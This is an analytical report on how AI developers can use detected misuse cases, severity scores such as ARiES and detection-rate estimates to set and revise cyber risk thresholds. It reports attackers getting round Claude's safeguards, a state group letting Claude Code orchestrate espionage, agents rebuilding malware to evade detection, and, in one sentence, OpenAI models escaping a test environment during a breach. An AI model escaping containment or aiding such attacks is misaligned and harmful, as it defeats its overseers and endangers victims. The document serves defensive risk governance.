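# Using detected misuse cases to set and revise AI risk tiers

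## Risk tiers, capability thresholds and detected misuse cases

Companies that build the most capable AI models sort them into tiers by how much harm the models could make possible, and attach stronger safeguards to the higher tiers. OpenAI has two tiers, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the kind that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and Critical capability as the kind that could open new, unprecedented ones. A High model must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, while a Critical model needs them during development. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at Critical for the first time. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, given the right tools and access, without a person guiding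 each step.

A model enters a tier when it crosses a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. Developers mostly infer that a model has crossed the threshold from key risk indicators, which are measurable proxies such as a score on a hacking test. The threshold is usually set before any model has the ability in question, so it is a kind of forecast of roughly where serious harm begins.

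Developers can also check the forecast against the misuse they detect. A misuse case is a documented instance of a person using a model, or trying to use one, to cause harm. The break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 does not count, because OpenAI's own models got out of a test environment and no person had set out to do damage. If people do serious damage with models below a threshold, the threshold may be too high. If years pass without anyone using a High model to cause the harm the High tier exists to prevent, the threshold may be too low, but it is also possible that the safeguards work or that the developer is not finding the cases.

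### Limits on ability and limits on risk

A capability threshold concerns the model alone, while a risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whatever the model's abilities. Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) collects examples. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI version might limit how many percentage points can be added to the chance of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage.

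Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because the public cares about harm, and capability is only a proxy for it. Fixing in advance how much risk it will accept also makes it harder for a company to justify accepting more when a launch is close. The company need not commit to today's safeguards, since it can use any measure that keeps the risk under the limit.

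Risk from AI misuse is hard to estimate. Aviation regulators can draw on a long record of flights and failures, but nobody has a comparable record for AI-assisted attacks on power grids, and the same general-purpose model that helps an attacker also helps many other people. A hard limit on estimated risk would also reward whoever produces the lowest estimate. Setting the limit requires value judgments too, about how much benefit offsets how much harm and how much a company should have to spend to reduce risk slightly further.

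So Koessler and colleagues recommend an indirect route. A company first sets a risk threshold. It then builds a risk model, a map of the steps that lead from a model's abilities to actual harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which risk would pass the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company makes its release decisions mainly by testing against it. Even then the risk threshold should only inform where the capability threshold goes, because the estimates behind it are so weak. (They add that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set the limit, since it is society that bears the harm.)

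That was in 2024, and the estimates are still unreliable. In July 2026, Anterola, Ball and colleagues tried in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* to translate company thresholds into expected harm, which is the number of attempts per year times the chance that one succeeds times the harm per success. They produced numbers for cyberattacks, but they describe every parameter value as their own illustrative assumption. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a number. Companies therefore still use capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. Misuse cases matter to the indirect route because they are among the few inputs to a risk model that come from real attackers.

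### Three developers' cyber thresholds

Real misuse is easiest to find in cybersecurity, where the leading developers have set quite different thresholds. The table paraphrases the wording that Anterola and colleagues compare.

| Framework | Cyber threshold, in paraphrase | What the wording describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025), High | The model removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | What the model can do |
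| OpenAI, same framework, Critical | With tools but no human help, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits; or, from a broad goal alone, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets | What the model can do |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | How much harm the model adds |
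| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (February 2026) | None | Nothing |

Anterola and colleagues judge that OpenAI's High tier and Google DeepMind's single threshold describe roughly the same danger, and neither of the other two companies has an equivalent of OpenAI's Critical tier. But a model can meet OpenAI's High description without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. For example, it might automate an intrusion from end to end but give attackers little advantage, perhaps because defenders use the same model to patch their systems first. Google DeepMind also specifies a comparison with a world without generative AI, a baseline that OpenAI's cyber wording doesn't include.

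The contrast is less sharp than it looks in the table. OpenAI derives its thresholds from threat models of severe harm, which its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition gives the severity needed for a risk threshold, but not the probability. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* treats cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale attacks by lowering the barriers for malicious actors or raising the impact they can achieve.

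Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy named the ability to enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyberattacks as a possible serious risk, but left both the threshold and the safeguards undecided. Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling either, and later versions have not restored it. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, has four thresholds: production of known types of chemical and biological weapons, production of novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development.

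The other two frameworks are also changing. In September 2026, Google added tracked tiers below its thresholds for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI is rewriting its framework. But two weeks later, OpenAI still described Astra's Critical rating in terms close to those of 2025.

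Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but it blocks much offensive cyber work by default and loosens the blocks for security professionals it has vetted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on a test of multistage cyber operations, with 50 trials at each level of access. Without vetting, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. With access for defensive work, four trials succeeded and the safeguards stopped the other 46 at some point. With access for authorised attack testing, nothing blocked the model and it completed 34. The model's underlying ability was the same throughout, but the release condition changed. The release condition is who can use a model and how: open weights that anyone can download, a public interface, vetted users, or the developer's own staff only. An estimate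 of harm has to account for this condition while a capability threshold leaves it out, which is one more reason why the two kinds of threshold can give different results for the same model.

The wording of a threshold also determines what a misuse case can prove. Suppose investigators establish that a gang used a model to break into a reasonably well-defended company from start to finish, with no skilled person steering it. Under OpenAI's wording, that one case is strong evidence that the model belongs at High, even if the gang stole nothing of value. Under Google DeepMind's wording, it is a single data point, and someone still has to find out how many such gangs there are, what they would have managed without the model, and how much damage they cause. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold to compare the case with, so the case could at most be a reason to write one.

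### The same words for models and for cases

Analysts also grade misuse cases, often as low, medium, high or critical. This case tier is the severity class of one detected case or one actor, and it has no fixed relation to the tier of the model involved. For example, a fraudster using a Critical model to polish a phishing email is a low case, while a crew shutting down a hospital with help from an old model below High is a critical one. The hospital case is the one that should worry whoever set the High threshold.

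Security people also use the same terms to rate the severity of software flaws. Within a few lines, NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* mentions a model rated Critical, 81 Firefox flaws that the browser's maker Mozilla classed as high severity, and 304 critical findings in the Linux operating system. A count of "critical" events is meaningless unless the reader knows which scale it uses.

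### Uplift, and what real use adds to tests

Whether a case counts against a threshold depends on uplift, meaning how much more harm an actor can do with the model than without it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), explains this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder's rungs are the resources the actor already has, such as money, expertise, equipment and access, and a model may add more. A modest model can be decisive for a state laboratory that lacks only one rung, but a novice who gains the same rung may still be far from the gate.

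An impressive test result can therefore go with very little uplift. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with an AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multistage bench work.

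*The PPOu Framework* (Josh Goldstein and Girish Sastry, 2024) divides the question of whether people will misuse an AI system into three stages: plausibility (whether anyone could use the system for a given harm at all), performance (how well the system does the job), and observed use (whether people in fact use it that way). Laboratory tests mostly address the first two, and misuse cases are evidence on the third.

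The evidence on AI models' cyber performance is now strong. In May 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. But Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports the institute's caution that its evidence does not show how these abilities perform against defended enterprise systems. The newest models also succeed almost every time on the longest tasks in the institute's narrower test suite, so those tasks are no longer much use as a key risk indicator.

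Observed use can fill part of that gap. The same month, Google disrupted a criminal group that had used a language model to find a previously unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool. The flaw let the group bypass two-factor authentication. No test could have established that criminals would try this, which software they would pick, or that they would plan a large operation around the flaw. But WTOP News' *Google disrupts hackers using AI to exploit an unknown weakness* (2026) also shows how much such a case can leave unknown. Google said only that the model was most likely neither its own Gemini nor Mythos, so outsiders cannot match the case to a model tier. The operation ended before it did any damage. The public account also does not establish whether skilled criminals would have found the flaw without the model, and so whether the model provided any uplift. Tests can examine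 this with a control group, which real cases almost never have.

### The loop, with an invented case

Suppose a developer's monitoring detects a crew using a model below the High tier to extort money from dental clinics. Reviewers grade the case high. It is the fourth such case that year, and the developer estimates that it detects one in five misuse cases, so it corrects the count to 20. If each case is one attempt, a quarter of attempts succeed and each success costs $400,000, the expected harm is $2 million a year. Analysts estimate that the same crews would have done $500,000 of damage without the model, which leaves $1.5 million of added harm. The developer had set its High threshold on the assumption that models below it would add at most $1 million a year of this kind of harm. It decides to lower the threshold, records the evidence and its reasons, and has an outside auditor check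 the work.

Every number in that chain is open to argument, especially the detection rate. Before moving the threshold, the company should run a backtest, which checks how the old and new thresholds would each have classified past cases. Tiers can also drift gradually toward the kinds and sizes of harm already observed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its framework that past deployment is an important source of information about existing risks, but that new kinds of severe risk may require safeguards against harms that have never occurred. A developer that has detected only extortion groups could repeat this process for years, improving its cyber threshold each time, without learning anything about where its threshold for biological weapons should be.

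## Collecting misuse cases and grading their severity

A misuse case starts as a lead, often an alert about a single account. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, a page on how the company's investigators work, leads come from automated detection tools, the enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. The investigators work out what the person was doing and how, and identify them if the evidence allows. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve the safeguards, and share some findings with governments, other investigators and the public.

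Different kinds of leads turn up different cases. An automated detector mostly finds requests that resemble the ones its designers had in mind, while a tip can start from harm that is already visible. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a Russian-run propaganda operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic that Anthropic found after a tip from outside researchers. Google can also find cases through victims, because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines Mandiant's investigations with evidence from Google's Gemini models and the group's other research.

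A developer rarely sees a whole operation. Anthropic can often watch people plan a propaganda campaign and write the material, but it loses sight of the campaign once it goes live and then relies on public reporting and data from other platforms. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may also use different AI models at different points in their work. Two companies can therefore each have evidence of part of the same case without knowing it.

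Investigators also have to decide what counts as one case. In October, OpenAI (2025) described a set of malware-writing accounts that it linked to Russian-speaking criminal groups because the users had posted evidence of the work in a Telegram channel. It judged that one operator was managing several accounts. One hacktivist in Anthropic's report used only stolen API keys, the credentials that let a customer's software use a model, for a month, so the activity appeared to come from the keys' real owners. The number of accounts can therefore be well above or below the number of attackers, and an estimate of attempts per year is better based on campaigns.

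### What a usable record contains

Testing a threshold takes much more information than banning an account, which an investigator can do as soon as the account has clearly broken the rules. The table shows a completed record for the invented dental-clinic crew.

| Field | Example entry | Why a threshold review needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and its tier | Exact version; below High when the crew used it | The case bears on the High threshold only if reviewers know which side of it the model was on |
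| Safeguards and release condition | Public interface with default blocks, which the crew got round | A failed safeguard calls for a different repair from a badly placed threshold |
| Actor's prior skill | Two years of phishing, no known network break-ins | This is the starting point for judging uplift |
| Task | Wrote the extortion software and searched a clinic's network for patient files | Reviewers can see which of the model's abilities mattered |
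| Stage of attack | Preparation, then work inside the network | Help during a live break-in may be harder to replace than help beforehand |
| Outcome | One clinic confirmed a loss of $400,000 | This gives the harm per success |
| Without the model | Probably phishing alone (low confidence) | Reviewers subtract this from the outcome to get the added harm |

Prior skill is difficult to establish because a developer usually observes people only while they are using the model. A polished program may reflect the model's skill more than the user's. Evidence from before the user's first login, such as old forum posts or arrests, helps. The last row is always a judgement, so the record should also state who made it, on what grounds and with how much confidence.

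Published cases often give little detail about which model version was used or what people would have done without it. For its cyber cases, Anthropic gives the models only as Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, three product lines that each include several versions of different ability. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) has headings for the actor, the AI activity, the non-AI activity and the impact. Separating AI from non-AI activity is useful because the investigator has to describe what people did by other means, but it doesn't provide an estimate of what they would have done without the model.

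### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has also tried to grade many cases on one scale. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity, extracted the attack methods from the summary, and matched them to ATT&CK, a catalogue of such methods that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. ATT&CK lists tactics, which are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques for achieving them. The accounts yielded 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

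Anthropic banned more than these 832 accounts during the year, but Guru and colleagues chose these because they had enough detail to map. Someone who is banned after asking two questions leaves very little to map, so the sample probably leans towards heavy users of Claude. The study also uses "accounts" and "actors" interchangeably, although one person can run several accounts.

Most of the activity was preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and about 65% used it to disguise malicious files. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines inside a network the attacker has already entered.

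Each account then received a score from 0 to 100, the AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), which is the sum of three signals:

- **Threat, up to 35 points.** This covers how clear the intent is, the actor's technical skill, outside intelligence about the actor, and efforts to avoid detection. Claude grades the skill from the actor's prompts and use of tools.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points.** Despite the name, this has nothing to do with the victim's defences. It covers how far the model can enable the requested harm and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and interfaces that other software can operate score highest, since they can automate actions.
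- **Impact, up to 30 points.** This combines scores from safety classifiers (programs that flag harmful use) with investigators' assessments of the actual or potential consequences.

The total places the account in one of four case tiers: low, medium, high or critical. The share of accounts rated medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they accept that better detection may explain part of the rise.

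The techniques offer some support for their reading. Account discovery, in which an attacker looks for valid user accounts inside a system, rose by 8.9% between the two halves, while phishing fell by 8.6%. Both changes fit a move from getting into systems towards working inside them. But the most common techniques hardly changed, and the median account used 16 techniques in both halves. The shift in techniques was therefore modest compared with the 1.7-fold rise in the higher case tiers.

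The position of the boundary between the low and medium tiers may account for some of the gap. The study does not give the scores that separate the tiers, but a third of accounts were above the low tier in one half and just over 50% were in the other, so the boundary must lie near the middle of the sample. Scores often bunch there, and a rise of a few points could move many accounts across. The score also includes points for the model's own capacity to help, so a stronger model can raise it even when attackers ask for the same things as before. A developer that wants to use the trend as evidence about a threshold should look at the three signals separately and hold the model version constant.

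### Adding the signals or multiplying them

Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues add them instead, which has large effects on cases with missing information.

Suppose the developer had found the dental-clinic crew earlier, when it had working extortion software but no known victim. Reviewers give the case 28 of 35 points for threat, 28 of 35 for vulnerability and 0 of 30 for impact. The additive score is 28 + 28 + 0 = 56. For a multiplicative score, they convert each signal to a fraction of its maximum and multiply the fractions, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 × 0 = 0, the same score as someone who poses no threat at all.

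| What investigators know | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| No known victim, small allowance for potential harm | 28 | 28 | 3 | 59 | 6 |
| One clinic extorted | 28 | 28 | 15 | 71 | 32 |

The middle row is closer to how ARiES would treat the crew, because its impact signal includes potential consequences. But the multiplied score stays close to zero until somebody finds a victim, which is too late for the developer to act early. Guru and colleagues give a second example, in which an inexperienced user experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself. Because the intent score is zero, the product is also zero. This would not be a misuse case in the sense used here, since nobody was trying to cause harm, but it would still be valuable evidence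 about what the model can do.

Adding the signals can also mislead, since cases with almost nothing in common can get the same total. A clumsy opportunist who gets little help from the model but happens to shut down a large clinic scores 14 for threat, 14 for vulnerability and 28 for impact. The sum is 56, the same as for the skilled crew with no victim, whereas multiplying gives 15 for the opportunist and 0 for the crew. The record should therefore keep all three signals alongside the total.

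Guru and colleagues state that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It is useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first and which behaviour to build detectors for. It cannot be used to calculate expected harm, which requires the chance of success, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance that an attack will succeed. Scores also cannot be added together, so two accounts at 40 are not equivalent to one at 80.

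Multiplication is the natural choice for that calculation, provided that reviewers don't score unknown values as zero. If the crew never attacked anyone, the case caused no harm and the multiplied score of zero is right. But if investigators lost track of the crew after the ban, they don't know whether it attacked anyone, and a range would reflect that uncertainty better than a zero.

It also helps to multiply likelihood by impact for a class of events, because a single past case has no frequency. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures from more than 1,200 incidents in the public AI Incident Database into 29 groups of technical weakness. It scores each group this way, adjusts the score for factors such as the setting in which the system operates, and runs simulations to see how far the result could vary. CORTEX rates weaknesses in AI systems, so it cannot grade the people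 who misuse them, but a developer could use the same arithmetic for a class of misuse such as "extortion of small clinics".

### Checks on the score

Threat analysts have long treated skill and a wide range of techniques as signs of a dangerous attacker. Guru and colleagues tested whether these traits go with a high ARiES score. Skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, after they removed the skill grade so that it wouldn't correlate with itself. The number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Squaring these figures shows that each trait accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. Attackers' skill also had little to do with the breadth of their methods. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

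Removing the skill grade from the score left the top six accounts in the same order and barely changed the ranking of all 832 (a rank correlation of 0.96). The ranking therefore depends little on Claude's ability to grade skill, which is reassuring because those grades mix the person's expertise with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the tools. But this tests only one part of the score. Checking whether the ranking is right would require comparing it with a measure from outside the score, such as victims' losses or a blind assessment by independent investigators.

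The correlations do not quite support Guru and colleagues' further conclusion that skill and breadth are weak predictors of how much uplift an attacker gets. ARiES includes intent, evasion and damage as well as the model's contribution, so an attacker can score highly with little uplift. For example, an expert who does great damage but uses Claude only to tidy up some code would still score many points for threat and impact.

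The stage of the attack was more informative. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, against 46.8 for the whole sample, and no other technique was nearly as strong a marker of high scores. This is a good reason to keep the stage of attack as a separate field.

### The November 2025 espionage case

An espionage campaign that compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries received the maximum score of 100. Anthropic reported the campaign in November 2025 and attributed it to a state-sponsored group. The group connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and let it run much of the campaign. Claude Code surveyed targets, exploited weaknesses, gathered passwords and moved through networks, choosing its own next steps. People set the strategy and directed the final removal of data.

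The group used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about the same as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. An analyst who graded cases by counting techniques would have given a middling grade to one of the most serious operations Anthropic has found.

Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration. The group built a system in which the model could link many stages of an attack without waiting for instructions. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration. Anthropic is discussing changes to the catalogue with MITRE, but until those are made, a developer that records only ATT&CK techniques will miss the feature that mattered most in this case.

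The perfect score is weaker evidence for ARiES than it may appear. Anthropic published the score seven months after it reported the operation, so ARiES's designers presumably had the case in mind. ARiES also has no separate signal for orchestration, so a hostile group with clear intent, an agentic tool and confirmed government victims would score close to the top even without orchestration.

### Judging uplift by speed, scale and depth

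Anthropic's September 2026 report assesses severity differently. Its investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation, and they discuss each case in prose without giving a total. The report covers seven kinds of misuse, including biological misuse. Anthropic states that it chose notable and novel cases over typical ones, so counting them would not show how common such misuse is.

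In one cyber case, affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another of their operations, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting access tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A single French-speaking hacktivist went after 42 political and media targets and broke into at least 14. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used Claude to search for flaws in network equipment, and one of its workflows identified more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month.

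Another case was a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. Its AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rebuilt it until it evaded them. This changed the depth of the operation as well as its speed, because defenders normally gain some time when they learn to recognise an attacker's tools.

None of these figures has a baseline for comparison. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. That is plausible for the lone hacktivist but less obvious for ShinyHunters, which had already carried out several large data thefts. Where an actor's earlier campaigns are on record, reviewers could reduce the uncertainty by comparing them with those it ran after it started using a model.

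The investigators found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique. Instead, models lowered the cost of labour by taking over research, tool-building and data-sorting that used to require a team. This kind of uplift is relevant to a threshold like OpenAI's High, which covers the removal of bottlenecks that stop attackers from scaling up. It is much less relevant to the part of OpenAI's Critical definition that covers new kinds of attack.

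The September report also complicates the lesson of the November 2025 case. Anthropic now describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes", because several of the most serious compromises came from operations in which a person directed every step. A case record therefore needs a field for each. The range the report describes would work as a simple scale for autonomy, from a model that gives advice in conversation, to one that carries out actions while a person chooses each target, to one that runs for hours or days with little supervision.

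### Reach without uplift

Propaganda campaigns need another measure of severity because they seldom cause losses measurable in dollars. Anthropic uses the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One is content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories indicate wider spread. Anthropic put the radio operation in the Central African Republic in Category Four. It put a French advertising agency's network of about 70 fake news sites in Category Two because hardly anyone outside the network engaged with the articles, although the network had published at least 8,913 of them.

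The scale measures how far a campaign spread, which can have little to do with what the model contributed. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) describes a Russian operation that ran a front think tank in Latin America. OpenAI rated it Category 5, the first operation at that level that it has disrupted. Yet the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material. The case is severe by reach, but it provides almost no evidence that a model's abilities are dangerous. A developer that moved its thresholds by case tier alone would get them badly wrong.

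### How OpenAI and Google describe the same trend

OpenAI and Google mostly publish individual case studies with an overall conclusion. In October, OpenAI (2025) wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks" to move faster and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. It had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Its later case studies involve similar help with routine work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose operators posed as US residents and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins, help sorting usernames and links, and edits to their work reports.

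Google's language has changed more. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. The May edition described a transition to the "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers. At least one new kind of case supported the stronger wording, that of the criminal group that planned a wide attack with an AI-assisted exploit. But the two editions have no common score, so readers cannot tell how much of the change was in the attacks and how much was in the description. Readers can at least debate the components of the ARiES trend, despite its problems.

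Google has an advantage over a developer that studies only its own accounts, because the latest edition listed on Google Cloud's *Threat Intelligence* page covers misuse of both Gemini and tools from outside Google. Those cases could help test a threshold shared by several companies, if Google recorded which model each attacker used.

### Public incident databases

Public databases collect cases about any company's models from the press and from volunteers. The best known are the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which covers AI incidents and controversies. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) automatically built a much larger one. They started with 683 million records, nearly all news articles, and used keywords and a language model to find about 777,000 reports of AI risk. Of these, 264,776 described a specific event. Grouping reports of the same event left 54,386 incidents.

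That figure does not measure misuse, because many of the entries concern AI systems that failed. The most common label in the classified data is a lack of capability or robustness, at about 20% of incidents. A category that combines cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm accounts for 18%, and fraud and targeted manipulation for 12%. The grouping also splits some events in two, and it produced 476 incidents in a test on 351 known ones.

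RiskNet grades each incident's severity using the four risk levels of the EU's AI Act. These levels mainly concern what an AI system is for, and none corresponds to OpenAI's High or Critical. The automatic grading is also weak. Two experts who labelled incidents independently agreed fairly well across the labels (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but the language model that graded the full collection matched the experts' risk level only 54% of the time in testing. Zhang and colleagues advise against using the labels to judge individual incidents.

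A more basic problem is that journalists often can't find out the facts that matter for risk tiers. RiskNet has fields for the AI system, the people involved, the cause, the outcome and the type and severity of harm. It has no fields for the model's tier, the attacker's prior skill or the likely result without AI, and a news article would seldom contain this information. Safeguards are also easy to overlook. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool that matches new AI products with past incidents. Its original eight features did not include existing safeguards, which the researchers added along with 12 other features after 21 people tried the tool and described what was missing.

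Developers can still use the databases to find leads. If a newspaper reports that police found AI-written code on the computers of a gang that extorted a clinic, a developer's investigators can search their own logs for the gang's activity and fill in the model version, the safeguards and the stage of attack. If they find nothing, the gang may have used another company's model, or the developer's own detectors may have missed the case.

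## Estimating the misuse that was not detected

The number of misuse cases a developer finds depends on how many there are and on how good the developer is at finding them:

detected cases = true cases × detection rate

The detection rate is the share of all misuse cases that the developer finds. Suppose a developer finds 40 cases one year and 70 the next, a rise of 75%. If better classifiers raised the detection rate from 20% to 35% over the same period, the true number of cases stayed at 200 (40 / 0.20 in the first year and 70 / 0.35 in the second).

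*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rise in reported AI incidents can come from more harm per unit of use, wider use, or more reporting. If the developer's user base doubled between the two years, a steady 200 cases would mean that misuse per user had halved. Expected harm depends on the total number of attempts, so a threshold review should use the total of 200. The rate per user is more useful for judging whether a new model attracts more misuse than the old one. A developer can count its own accounts, but nobody knows how many people run an open-weight model after downloading it.

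### Who is missing from the count

Some attackers are much harder to detect than others. Anthropic reports that sophisticated and persistent actors continuously test its safeguards and try to evade detection. Their detection rate is probably below average, and it may fall if the developer stops improving its detectors.

Other attackers may switch to models the developer does not monitor. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), notes that the more sophisticated ones may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, and concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers are doing. This inference is reasonable, but nobody has counted the attackers who switched. Those who move to an open-weight model add nothing to the harm done with the original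 developer's model, but their absence from the data removes some of the most informative cases for judging how dangerous models of a given ability are, wherever people get them.

Only some detected cases are published, and these can differ greatly from the rest. AI directly carried out or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report, but only 6.5% of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied used Claude for lateral movement. The two figures measure different things over different periods, but a reader who treated the published operations as a representative sample would probably still greatly overestimate how autonomous ordinary misuse is.

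The share of accounts in the higher case tiers rose from 33.5% to 56.1%, and Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may also explain part of the rise. For that to be true, detection must have improved more for the higher tiers than for the lower ones, because finding twice as many accounts in every tier would leave the shares unchanged.

Suppose there were 900 malicious accounts in each half, with 300 in the medium tier or above and 600 in the low tier. If the developer detects 20% of each group, it finds 60 and 120, so the higher group makes up 33% of detected accounts. If the detection rate for the higher group then rises to 50% and the other stays at 20%, the developer finds 150 and 120, and the higher group's share rises to 56%. A 2.5-fold improvement in detecting the more serious accounts would therefore explain the entire rise. That would be a large improvement for six months,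 but a smaller one could still explain a good part of the rise.

Later comparisons will be even harder. Anthropic has used the study to update its classifiers to detect the highest-risk actors, and it is expanding them to catch techniques associated with high scores. This is a sensible use of the findings, but it will tend to raise the share of serious cases among those detected next year, even if attackers do nothing new.

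### When the count is zero

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models in the period its September report covers. This finding falls well short of showing that the models add no cyber risk.

If a developer can expect to detect λ cases in a year, and the cases occur independently, the chance that it detects none is e^−λ. This chance falls to 5% when λ is about 3, so after a year without a detected case, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the expected number of detected cases is at most about 3. Dividing this limit by the detection rate gives a limit for true cases. The true number could be as high as about 10 if the detection rate is 30%, or about 60 if it is 5%. If the detectors cannot recognise this kind of misuse at all, a year without a detected case puts no limit on the true number.

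Anthropic says the safeguards on Mythos greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, so the count of zero may reflect the safeguards more than the model. Detection may also be better than usual on Fable, because Anthropic keeps queries to that model for 30 days to look for misuse, according to Mishcon de Reya.

The same arithmetic applies to samples of conversations. If reviewers find no misuse in n randomly chosen conversations, the true share of misuse could still be as high as about 3/n. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, looked for new kinds of misbehaviour by OpenAI's own models in ChatGPT traffic, and set their limit of detection at about 0.003% of conversations, which is the 3/n bound for 100,000 clean conversations. In a service with a billion conversations, 0.003% would be 30,000. They also warn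 that a sample of one million conversations is unlikely to include a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million; the chance is about 10%.

A small count of detected cases is nearly as uncertain as a count of zero. Even if the developer in the dental-clinic example was exactly right about its 20% detection rate, finding four cases would be consistent with an expected total of anywhere from about 5 to 51, because of chance alone. With the other assumptions unchanged, the added harm would be between about $400,000 and $3.8 million a year, and the developer's $1 million limit is well inside that range.

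### Estimating the total from two channels

A developer can estimate its detection rate from the cases it already has if they came through at least two separate channels. The method is called capture-recapture, and ecologists use it to count animals. They mark the animals in a first catch, release them, and see how many in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a developer's classifiers find 60 misuse cases in a year, outside intelligence finds 40, and 12 cases appear in both lists. The classifiers therefore found 12 of the 40 cases on the outside list, or 30%. If they also found 30% of all cases, the total is 60 / 0.30 = 200.

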